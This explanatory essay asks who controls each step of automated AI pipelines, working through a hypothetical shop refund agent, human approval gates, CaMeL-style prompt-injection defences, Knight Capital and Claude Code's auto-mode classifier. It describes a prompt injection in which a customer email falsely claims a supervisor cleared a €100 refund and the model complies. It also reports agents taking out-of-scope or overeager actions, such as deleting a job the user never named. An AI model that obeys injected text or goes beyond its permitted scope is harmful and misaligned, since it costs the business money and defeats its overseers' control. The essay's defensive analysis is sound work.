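# Who controls the next action in automated AI pipelines: human oversight, auditability and reversibility

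## Automated pipelines and what it means to control the next step

An automated AI pipeline is a series of automated steps that takes a task from a request to its effects in the world. A step is one unit of work, such as looking up a record, making a payment or sending a message. Some steps use a model, now usually a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to take in text and produce text.

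*Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examined 6,003 such pipelines published as templates by users of n8n, a platform for connecting apps and services with little programming. In 31% of them the model mainly wrote text, in 18% it extracted facts from text, and in 17% it planned and carried out a task of several steps. In about seven out of ten, the model's output can reach an outside service such as an email system or a database.

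At each step of an automated pipeline, a model, a fixed procedure written in code, or a person determines what happens next. Which of the three it is affects how far people should trust the pipeline, whether an investigator can later establish what happened, and how much of the damage people can repair when a step goes wrong.

To make a payment, run a command or change a database, a model has to produce a tool call, which is a request for outside software to do it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* (2024), a guide for developers from the company behind the model Claude, describes the mechanism. Developers give the model a description of each available tool, and when the model is going to use one, its reply contains a block that requests it. Ordinary software reads the block, runs the tool and returns the result. Because the request always comes before the action, developers can place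 a gate between the two, where a person or a program allows the proposed action, blocks it or passes it to someone else before it runs.

### Workflows and agents

Anthropic sorts pipelines that contain models into two kinds. In a workflow, code fixes the order of the steps in advance, even if models carry out some of them. In an agent, the model chooses the next step, acts through tools, observes the result and chooses again. The loop often ends when the task is complete, though developers commonly add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

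*Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, distinguishes workflows from agents by who controls the next action while the system is running. Several models with job titles, debating and voting, are still a workflow if developers set every branch and stopping rule beforehand. A system with a neat flow chart can still be an agent if the model changes the chart during the run. A loop doesn't make a system an agent, because workflows have loops too. If a model drafts a plan and software then executes it without deviation, the plan is a single-use workflow, because the model has no control once execution starts.

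A builder can choose separately who or what controls each step of a pipeline. In the documentation for Agent Framework, its toolkit for building these systems, Microsoft tells developers to ask at each step whether the model should figure out what to do, code should determine the outcome or a human should make the call. Microsoft says most real applications combine these approaches, with code setting the order and models handling the steps that need reasoning. It describes letting the model decide as powerful for open-ended work but a liability "when the process itself has rules".

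### One refund, three ways

A hypothetical online shop handles refund requests in a six-step pipeline: read the customer's email, look up the order, decide eligibility, pay the refund, email the customer, and close the ticket. The shop refunds damaged goods for up to 30 days after delivery. A customer writes that a €60 lamp arrived with a cracked base and asks for the money back. The lamp was delivered 12 days ago.

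When the pipeline runs as a workflow, a model first reads the email and fills in a form with the order number and the complaint. Code fetches the order, finds that the two dates are 12 days apart, within the 30-day limit, and refunds €60 to the card the customer used. A model then writes a courteous reply, and code closes the ticket. The model performs two of the six steps and does not choose their sequence.

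When the model runs as an agent, it receives the email, the shop's written refund policy and a set of tools for searching orders, paying refunds, sending emails and closing tickets. It requests the order record and concludes that the customer is eligible for a refund. It could then pay immediately, ask for a photograph, or check whether this customer has reported three other cracked lamps this year. For this easy email, it pays the refund, emails the customer and closes the ticket, and the log looks almost exactly like the workflow's.

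A harder email shows the difference between the workflow and the agent. Suppose the lamp came 34 days ago and the customer has spent two weeks in hospital since then. The workflow refuses the refund, as it would for anyone on day 34. The agent may refuse too, or it may find a sentence in the policy about exceptional circumstances and pay the refund. It may also decide differently if it gets the same email tomorrow.

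A support worker could be required to approve each of the agent's steps in the lamp case: reading the email, doing the lookup, finding eligibility, making the payment, wording the reply and closing the ticket. The worker would click six times, and only one of those clicks would move money. This is about the most laborious form of human oversight (people approving, watching, interrupting or correcting an automated system's actions).

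In practice, teams mix these designs. *Workflow vs. Agent* gives a typical arrangement in which a script handles simple refunds and an agent handles the conversation in other cases. Much then depends on the step that decides which cases are simple, and a builder could assign that step to a rule, a model or a person without anyone outside noticing the difference.

### Five powers over one step

Control over a step consists of five powers: setting the available options, choosing among them, authorising the choice, stopping the step and reversing it afterwards. Saying that "the model controls the payment" in the agent's run omits most of this detail.

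Suppose the shop's engineer built the payment tool so that it pays only to the original card and never more than €100. The model then can't send €500 to a stranger, whatever it outputs, but it chooses what to do within those limits. Whether someone must approve its choice is a separate question, as is who can suspend the tool while a payment is on its way. The shop may not be able to reverse a payment on its own. Staff can perhaps cancel one that is still pending, but once the money has arrived they have to ask the customer to return it.

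| Power over the €60 payment | Workflow | Agent | Agent with a person approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the options | The engineer who wrote the branches: pay in full or refuse | The engineer who built and capped the payment tool | The same engineer, who also designed the approval screen |
| Choosing | The engineer's 30-day rule | The model | The model |
| Authorising | Nobody separately | Nobody, below the cap | The support worker |
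| Stopping | Staff who can switch the pipeline off | The same staff, and a limit on rounds | The same staff, the limit and the support worker |
| Reversing | The shop while the payment is pending, then only the customer | The same | The same |

The bottom row never changes. Adding an approver does nothing for the shop's chances of getting the money back.

Published designs split the powers in much the same way. *LLM-as-Code* (2026), which proposes keeping the flow of control in ordinary code, treats an open-ended task such as exploring a program for security issues as a loop. The code sets the maximum number of steps and contains the checks that end the loop, while the model makes the decision at each step.

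*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) makes a related distinction between agency and autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out, and it shrinks when an agent has few tools. Autonomy is the extent to which an agent's designers let it operate without its user. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unwatched all day has little agency and a lot of autonomy, while an agent that has many tools but asks for feedback as it works has a lot of agency and little autonomy. In terms of the five powers, setting the options changes an agent's agency and authorising changes its autonomy, so a shop worried about its refund agent can limit either.

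Tang and colleagues analyzed an invoice pipeline in which a model extracts the vendor and amounts from each uploaded invoice. Code then cleans up the model's output, checks for duplicates, compares the invoice with a database and chooses the next branch. If the case is ambiguous, the pipeline messages a person and waits for them to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid or archive it. The model takes no outside action, but everything downstream depends on the figures it extracts. The checks mostly catch broken formats, duplicates and inconsistencies, so a wrong amount in the correct format can pass through.

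### Formal and effective control

A person can formally hold one of these powers without affecting what happens. Formal control is the power over a step that a design, a contract or a job title gives a party. A party has effective control if the step would have been different had that party judged otherwise.

Formal control is the easier of the two to count. Tang and colleagues searched the stored design of each n8n pipeline for paths of up to six links from a model's output to an outside action. In 41.8% of the pipelines, such a path included fixed logic, such as a condition or a format check. In 26.5%, they found neither fixed logic nor a person between the output and the action. In 2.8%, or 167 pipelines, a path included a person's approval.

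That last figure could be off in either direction. The labelling leaned towards human control, since one approval on any path put the whole pipeline in the human group. It could also miss human control. One of the study's examples saves its replies as drafts in a mailbox, and a search for approval steps would probably miss the person who later presses send. Public templates also lean towards tutorials and demonstrations, so a bank's private pipelines may look different. Even a perfect count of approval points in designs would not show whether the people at those points read what they approve.

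A support worker who clicks through 300 refunds a day and has not refused one since spring still has formal power, because no money moves without the click. But effective control requires judgement, and this worker exercised none, since they would have approved €100 for the lamp as readily as €60. The model's proposals go through unaltered, so effective control over the amount has moved to the model. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) quotes a description of this kind of role from the debate on weapons, where a human's task may consist in "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

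The shop can't tell from the log whether the approver is checking the refunds, because a careful approver would also say yes 300 times if the model got every refund right. Researchers can measure how often people approve requests, but a high rate alone isn't evidence either way. The shop would learn more by slipping a plainly wrong refund into the queue to see whether the approver rejects it.

The engineer who wrote the 30-day rule is the opposite case. Suppose the engineer left the shop three years ago and has no formal power there. If the engineer had chosen 45 days, the customer with the 34-day-old lamp would have the money by now. The engineer therefore has effective control over the case without being present or knowing about it. That control weakens when the rule covers cases the engineer never considered. If the shop has since started selling sofas, which customers may leave in their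 boxes for weeks, the rule applies to them even though nobody ever decided whether it should. Current staff who can edit the rule share the control, provided they know it exists.

Next, suppose the shop gets tired of delays and lets any refund through if the supervisor has not answered within ten minutes. At three in the morning, the supervisor still has the formal power to authorise refunds but is asleep, so even a refund the supervisor would find absurd goes out. Effective control belongs to whoever set the deadline and decided what happens when nobody answers. It returns to the supervisor at nine, when they are back at the screen, so control of the same approval step shifts twice a day. This is easy enough to avoid. Tang and colleagues describe an n8n template for publishing content in which approval leads to publication, rejection leads to a separate procedure, and a timeout sends the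 request up to a manager.

In the final case, the customer's email about the lamp has an extra line saying that the supervisor has already cleared a €100 refund and that the eligibility check is unnecessary. The model complies. The customer has none of the powers over the payment, but different wording in the email would have changed the payment, so by the test the customer had effective control.

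An honest email about a cracked lamp also changes the outcome. The honest customer supplies a fact that the shop's policy asks for, and the policy determines the outcome, whereas the dishonest customer supplies the decision itself. The test identifies everyone who made a difference, but not whether they were entitled to make it. Keeping instructions apart from untrusted text is a technical problem with partial remedies.

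### Scales of automation and autonomy

Engineers were ranking ways of dividing work between people and machines long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate remote underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation. The original table runs to three pages. Most later writers use a condensed version, which goes roughly like this:

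1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the alternatives to a few.
4. The computer suggests one.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
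9. The computer acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

The approved refund is at level 5, and the ten-minute default matches level 6 almost exactly. The plain workflow falls between levels 7 and 9, depending on who gets a report.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) replaced the single ladder with four classes of function, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. This suits the invoice pipeline much better than one number would, because a model acquires the information, code makes most of the selections, and a person handles the doubtful cases. They also warned that automation changes human work instead of just replacing it, and can require new coordination from the operator. A support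 worker who used to decide refunds and now reviews a model's decisions has a different job and may be worse at it.

Feng and colleagues rank the autonomy of language-model agents by the role left to the user, who may be a person or another AI system. An operator does the planning, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant can comment, pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take over. The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck, needs a password or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

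They argue that an agent's level of autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still have to consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a small, well-defined job. That seems right, and it means that designers can't excuse a system acting alone just by saying it has become good enough. Their proposed measurement fits this distinction less well. An evaluator first runs the agent with no help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set success rate. The involvement needed at that point determines the level. The procedure therefore gives a lower level to an agent that fails the unaided round, whether it failed because its designers made it wait for approval or because it is not very good.

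Each step of the refund pipeline has its own level of automation, so a single number for the whole pipeline leaves out a lot. For example, the order lookup may run with nobody watching while the payment waits for a signature. The ten-level scale also uses "the computer" for both the engineer's 30-day rule and the model, although the rule gives the same answer every time and the model might not. Its levels don't show who can reverse an action, and none of the scales includes the customer with the doctored email.

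A level also does not distinguish formal from effective control. The worker with 300 clicks and a worker who reads every request are both at level 5. Feng and colleagues nearly concede this about their own ranking. They observe that a safety framework might treat an agent that can earn money unaided as more dangerous than one that first needs its user's approval, but that the risks are similar if the only barrier is a simple approval.

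### Tracking and tracing

The email case left open how to distinguish control by the right people, for the right reasons, from mere influence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven offer an account of this distinction. They started from the dispute over autonomous weapons, in which many states and campaigners agreed that "meaningful human control" was necessary but had no detailed theory of what it meant. They based their theory on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that a person is morally responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one mind to a whole system of people, software and rules, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

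The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons and the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts were different, its behaviour would have to change to match. A system can have a good record without meeting this condition. One of their examples is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies in photographs by whether there was snow in the background. Similarly, a refund model that actually pays customers for being polite would have a good record as long as the polite customers happened to be the ones with broken lamps.

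These reasons can come from designers and legislators as well as the person at the screen. The departed engineer's rule can therefore keep a payment under human control years later, at least for lamps.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold that person accountable for those effects. The same person must meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but regard its use as the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept the responsibility but overestimate the weapon. None of them satisfies the condition, even though they are all conscientious. The same problem can easily arise in the shop if an engineer knows that emails can sway the model but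 assumes that the support manager is checking, while the manager feels answerable but doesn't know that emails can have this effect.

Arbitrarily designating someone as responsible does not achieve tracing. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, illustrates this with the case of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian who died in a 2018 crash with an Uber-operated self-driving car. For tracing to hold, the safety driver would also need suitable training and a system that makes it technically feasible to act on the responsibility.

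Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare a system that no responsible person understands and endorses to a manipulated or brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons. The shop's model is in that position while it processes the doctored email. Their account does not require the people in control to have good aims. A shop that deliberately builds its pipeline to stall honest claimants until they give up can still have it under meaningful human control.

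Some critics of autonomous weapons think that control at such a distance does not count as control. The legal scholar Mary Ellen O'Connell and the philosopher Peter Asaro hold that a human operator must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. For the shop, a person would have to approve each payment when it is due.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reply that being in control does not require closeness to the act in space or time. They draw on Mark Roorda's argument that a commander who properly follows NATO's targeting procedures will release a weapon only where it can behave as intended, and will be clearly accountable otherwise. They accept the general point but don't think following procedures is enough, because a commander can follow every one and still not grasp what the weapon will do, in which case tracing fails. They also agree with critics that the robotic weapons of the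 time would not be under meaningful human control if left to start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment.

For refunds, the reply mostly works. A cap and a 30-day rule, set by somebody who understood them, control far more than the worker's 300 clicks did. But the reply depends on someone having foreseen the circumstances in which the system will act. That is plausible for a rule that compares two dates, but much less plausible for an agent that reads whatever customers write. For such an agent, the demand for a decision close to the act is still partly justified.

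Kozlovski adds that reasons, weighed against each other, sometimes do not single out one best action, a difficulty that more foresight would not solve. If the customer half admits to having knocked the lamp off a table while unpacking it, a sensible manager could defend a full refund, half the money or a free replacement base. A pipeline could track every relevant reason and still leave that choice open. If no person makes it, the habits of a model or the order of the branches in the code will determine the outcome.

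## Steps chosen by fixed procedures

When code controls a step, an engineer has chosen the action in advance for a whole class of cases. The most complete way to do this is a workflow, which Microsoft recommends when the order of steps must be guaranteed, as in a customer sign-up that runs a compliance check before opening an account. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026), a paper on translating old business programs, describes how a small change in a model's output can send a run down a different path when the model controls the order, making runs hard to reproduce and their cost hard to predict.

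Engineers can also let a model choose the next action but restrict its options. The simplest restriction is a list of allowed actions. The shop's refund agent can't delete a customer's account because it has no tool for that.

A limit on each payment does not limit total spending. If a shop caps each refund at €100, its pipeline could still pay 500 refunds of €99 overnight, and the shop would lose €49,500. A daily limit of €2,000 would stop the payments after the twentieth refund.

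A credential is the key or password that software presents to another system. If the order search runs on a read-only credential, the database rejects any change the pipeline requests, even if the pipeline's own checks have failed. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) extends this to agents that delegate work to other agents. If agent *i* holds permissions K<sub>i</sub>, the agent it delegates to may hold only a subset, K<sub>i+1</sub> ⊆ K<sub>i</sub>, so authority can never grow along the chain.

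Time limits cap how long a run lasts, and rate limits cap how many requests it makes per minute. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends rate limits and explicit time or money budgets when several agents work in parallel. Someone still has to decide what happens when the time runs out, as the shop's ten-minute default showed.

### The refund pipeline as a state machine

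A state machine describes a process that is always in exactly one of a finite set of states. A table lists the action and next state for each pair of state and event. The version below gives the shop's workflow a €100 cap and a queue for staff.

| State | Event | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | The form has an order number and the reason "damaged" | Look up the order | Checking |
| New | Any other form | Add the ticket to the staff queue | With staff |
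| Checking | The item arrived within the last 30 days and cost €100 or less | Pay the price to the original card | Paying |
| Checking | The item arrived more than 30 days ago | Email a refusal | Closed |
| Checking | Anything else | Add the ticket to the staff queue | With staff |
| Paying | The bank confirms the payment | Email the customer | Closed |
| Paying | The payment fails, or a minute passes with no answer | Add the ticket to the staff queue | With staff |

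The case of the €60 lamp with the cracked base goes from New to Checking to Paying to Closed. A model again fills in the form and writes the email. No row leads from New to Paying, so no email can produce a payment without the date check, whatever its wording.

Suppose another customer writes that the lamp's base was cracked and that it began to smoke when plugged in, and asks whether the two others they own are safe to use. The form offers four reasons: damaged, not delivered, changed mind and other. If the model picks "other", the ticket goes to staff. If it picks "damaged", which is also true, the code pays €60, a model writes a courteous reply, and the ticket closes without anyone at the shop learning that its lamps may catch fire.

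Both runs follow the table exactly. The model chose none of the steps, but the one word it chose determined whether a person read the email. The engineer can later add a fifth reason to cover safety problems, but adding reasons helps only with the kinds of cases someone has already thought of.

### How much deployed systems rely on fixed paths

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. It draws on interviews with the teams behind 20 systems and a survey of 306 practitioners, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from the 86 survey responses about systems in production or pilot use. In 16 of the 20 interview cases, engineers had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance system always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks, and the model has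 freedom only within each task. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in an isolated test environment.

The survey asked how many steps a system runs before a person intervenes. Of the 60 people with deployed systems who answered, 68% said about ten at most, and 47% said fewer than five. The interviewed teams said they limited steps partly because model planning is unpredictable. They also restricted access. One team's agents write bug reports but can't change the live system, and another team's agents have the same permissions as the employee they are helping.

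Pan and colleagues recruited largely through their own networks and events, and warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The step count is also a poor measure of risk. The refund pipeline moves money at the fourth of its six steps, so a ten-step limit would never interrupt it.

Smaller studies from 2026 had similar findings. For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies about software development. Seven companies used AI only as an assistant, four gave agents bounded tasks such as reviewing code, and one ran several agents together. Nobody at the four companies using agents for bounded tasks reported an agent completing a whole stage of the pipeline alone. *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (2026), a firm's study of its own system,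 reported an average of 2.9 human interventions per request over 7.8 cycles of work. A cycle isn't the same as a step, so these figures are only loosely comparable with the survey's.

Some fixed paths now start out as agent behaviour. *Progressive Crystallization* (2026) describes a method in which an agent handles unfamiliar cases, and software turns the patterns that recur and pass tests into fixed workflows. People review the final code, and a workflow that stops working goes back to the agent. At the one organisation that supplied the results, cost fell by more than 70% while volume doubled. The method would save much less where most cases are new.

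### Fixing the plan before reading the email

The customer who wrote that a supervisor had already cleared a €100 refund was attempting a prompt injection, which is text that gets a model to follow instructions from someone with no right to give them. Some defences have a model write the whole plan before any model reads untrusted text. The best known of these is Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on a 2023 proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to split the work between two models.

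In the mechanism described in *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a planning model receives the trusted request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When the program needs a fact from an email, a second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the fact as a value. The planning model never sees this value. The interpreter labels each value with its source and permitted readers, and checks those labels against the developer's policies before each tool call.

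In the shop, the trusted request would be to handle the ticket under the refund policy. The doctored email can't remove the eligibility check, because the program already contains it. The email might still cause the reading model to return €100 as the amount. This does no harm if the program takes the price from the order record. If the program takes the amount from the email, the customer gets €100 unless a policy forbids payments based on emailed figures.

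The labels can prevent leaks that a list of allowed actions can't. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that once a system is allowed to send email, a manipulated model can put confidential data into a plausible message.

Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces usefulness vary widely. Tallam cites the original result on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, where CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% without the defence. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that one agent divides among several others. With CaMeL, task success fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), CaMeL completed only 30.0% of tasks with no attack present, and processed 4.86 times as much text as the baseline.

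Part of the disadvantage is that the program has to handle a tool's output before any planner has seen it, so Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of the output format to every tool. Stronger models seem to cope better, though the trend across the five models they tested wasn't entirely consistent.

They also found that the protection doesn't automatically extend to systems of several agents. If one agent copies text from an untrusted source into its request to another, the second agent treats that text as an instruction from its user. They proved, under mild assumptions, that any hierarchy of two or more agents with an untrusted source has this gap, even if CaMeL protects each agent separately. Their repair splits every message into an instruction that may not depend on any tool's output and a set of values hidden from the receiving planner. In 949 test cases per model,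 an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with the repair.

Planning ahead is harder for agents that operate a computer through its screen, since the planner can't know what the screen will show. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches for everything it could anticipate, such as a cookie banner. Their plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five tool calls and four branches on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance on 109 tasks that the unprotected agent had solved, counting a task as done if any of five attempts worked. On the first attempt, the share was 28%.

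A fixed plan also leaves the choice of branch open to influence. A page that misleads the reading model can send the run down a branch that the planner wrote for another situation, and the two cross-checks that Foerster and colleagues tried did not reliably prevent this. The smoking lamp case had the same weakness without an attacker, because the model's reading of the email selected the path even though the email couldn't add a step.

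A plan written in advance can at least be checked before any tool runs. CaMeLoT converts the program into a state machine much like the shop's, and a model checker then tests every path through it against the developer's rules. The shop could require AG(pay ⇒ date_checked), which means that on every path, the date must be checked before any payment. If a path breaks the rule, the checker returns that path as a counterexample and the planning model tries again. Nikolaou and colleagues simplify loops to keep the number of states finite, so the checker sometimes rejects a safe plan.

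### Six ways to intervene during a run

Rules can also act while a pipeline runs. Most gates only allow or block an action, which Tallam argues is too crude for agents. In the five-plane architecture, one component makes every decision, and four existing layers of company security (network, identity, device and data) carry the decisions out. The component can intervene in six ways and at seven points, from forming a plan to writing the record.

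| Intervention | What it does | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Suspends the run until a condition is met | Hold a payment during a fraud check |
| Modify | Rewrites the proposed action before it runs | Change €100 to the €60 on the order |
| Escalate | Sends the decision to a higher authority, often a person, and waits | Ask the manager about the day-34 lamp |
| Narrow | Lets the run continue with fewer permissions | Allow refunds on this order only |
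| Defer | Lets the action go ahead once a later condition holds, with a deadline | Pay when the courier has collected the lamp |
| Rollback | Returns to a saved state and runs compensating actions | Cancel the pending payment and reopen the ticket |

Tallam claims that these six cover every decision such a system needs to make, and calls the argument structural, "not a formal proof". The shop's cases are enough to test the claim.

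The list of outcomes includes neither "allow" nor "refuse", and the architecture treats refusing a refund as a pause that never ends. The customer with the day-34 lamp would notice the difference, because a refusal gives them an answer they can appeal, while an endless pause leaves the ticket open. A designer could get an effect similar to refusal by removing all of the agent's permissions, but adding the two missing outcomes would be simpler. Pause and defer overlap so much that one of them could probably be removed.

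The smoking lamp is harder because the agent never proposed the step the shop needs, a warning to its safety staff. If the agent writes a full plan first, modify can insert the warning. If it picks one step at a time, there is no plan to rewrite, and a component that reacts to proposed actions has nothing to react to until the agent tries to close the ticket.

Some actions can't be rolled back. Tallam concedes that nobody can unsend an email, and so requires explicit permission in advance for actions that no later step can make up for. The six are a useful checklist for designing a gate, and richer than the usual two, but they aren't sufficient as they stand. Nobody has yet run the full architecture against a live agent benchmark, and the measurements so far cover only the component that makes the decisions.

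### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed American shares, lost more than $460 million when its software made unwanted trades for 45 minutes one morning. No AI was involved. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the incident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

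Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had used a counter to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and didn't test Power Peg again. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. Nobody checked the technician's work, and no written procedure required a check.

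From about 8:01 on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which had no working counter and kept sending orders. The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, roughly 1,500 a second.

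Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a limit of $2 million, but no software enforced it. Engineers searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

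Speed was only part of the problem. Staff had the emails almost an hour and a half before the market opened, and they had the authority to disconnect the router at any moment afterwards. But they did not clearly understand what was wrong and had no guidance on when to disconnect it. The SEC found that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event, and it faulted Knight for having no automatic limit on the firm's total exposure. Such a limit would have worked as fast as the router. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013).

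### Whether written rules keep people in control

Defenders of fixed procedures often argue that a rule keeps people in control because people wrote it. This argument has considerable merit, because anyone at the shop can read the 30-day rule, predict what it will do to a given customer, and change it before the next email goes out. A model's judgement is harder to read, predict or change.

Knight is a counterexample. People wrote every line of the router's code, but nobody decided that it should keep buying shares after an order was complete. That behaviour came from a function abandoned in 2003, a change in 2005 and an incomplete installation in 2012, none of which did much harm at the time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition requires a person who understands what the system can do and answers for it, so somebody had to know what the pieces did together as well as write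 the code.

Writing a rule gives people control only while someone still understands it, tests it when the code around it changes, and can stop it in time.

Plan-first designs also weaken the argument, because a model writes the plan. A person could approve each plan before it runs, which Foerster and colleagues count as an advantage. But their plans averaged 213 lines of code, too much for anyone to read for a €60 lamp, and about half the branches and steps in a plan never ran. It is more realistic for the shop's engineer to write the few rules that every plan must satisfy, such as the date check before payment, and have software check the plans against them. CaMeLoT can use a model to translate such rules from plain English into logic, but a person should read the translation.

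## Steps chosen by the model, and checks by a second model

The model in an agent's loop keeps no memory of its own between rounds. The software therefore usually sends it the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions, the task, and every earlier tool call with its result each round.

In the shop, the run for the lamp delivered 34 days ago might go like this:

1. The model receives the refund policy, the customer's email and the tool descriptions. It requests the order record.
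2. The record shows a price of €60 and a delivery 34 days ago. The model requests the customer's earlier tickets.
3. The search finds no earlier refunds. The model requests an email asking when the customer was in hospital.
4. The customer replies with dates that cover half the refund period. The model requests a payment of €60.
5. The payment tool reports success. The model writes a short summary with no tool call in it, and the run ends.

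In most agents, a reply without a tool call ends the run. The software doesn't check whether the task is complete, so a model that wrote "I have refunded the customer" without requesting the payment would still end the run. A limit, a gate or a person can also end a run.

### What an open path gains and costs

No engineer had to foresee the hospital stay. The model's question to the customer depended on what the earlier searches returned, and the payment depended on the customer's answer.

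The same openness makes it hard to grant permissions beforehand, as *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues) explains. A phone's owner can grant permissions while installing an app because the developer already knows what the app needs. An agent's behaviour depends on what its tools return during the run, so nobody can list in advance all the data it will use.

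An agent may also take steps that nobody wanted. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked up the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent understands the goal but does more than the user would approve of.

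Agents seem more likely to propose actions outside their permitted scope when they have to work out more for themselves. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, to Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. When the request named its target, the agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 0%, 0% and 3% of cases, respectively. When they had to infer the targets from a range of ticket numbers, they did so in 38%, 63% and 34% of cases. Each group had only 32 requests, but the difference is large for all three agents.

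### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Claude Code runs commands and edits files for software developers. By default, it used to ask users to approve each action, and they approved nearly all of them. In March 2026 Anthropic described auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, makes most of these decisions instead. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

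Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code can read, search and do anything the user has specifically permitted in the settings without a check. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later through version control. The classifier judges the rest: commands, web requests, calls to outside services, the launching of further agents, and changes to files outside the project. Auto mode suspends any permission in the user's settings that is broad enough to let any code run.

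The classifier works in two stages. It first outputs only a yes or no, and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it blocks the action, it runs again on the same material, this time with reasoning before the decision. Its instructions contain more than twenty rules about what to block, a few exceptions, and guidance on interpreting the user's intent. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

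The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it, or the tool results, which might contain a prompt injection. A separate program scans those results for injections before the agent reads them, and attaches a warning to anything suspicious.

Suppose the shop put such a classifier in front of its payment tool. The classifier would receive the shop's instruction to handle the ticket under the refund policy and the agent's request to pay €100, but not the doctored email or the order record. The email's false line about a supervisor's clearance therefore couldn't affect its decision, but it also couldn't check the request against the lamp's price of €60. Anthropic accepts a similar limitation. If the user never named a particular job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's number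 in a search or made it up.

Agents that delegate work need an extra check because the second agent treats the first agent's instruction as if it came from the user. Peters-Gill and colleagues found something similar with CaMeL. Auto mode checks the instruction when the first agent delegates, while the classifier can still compare it with the user's request. Auto mode reviews the second agent's actions again before the results go back to the first agent.

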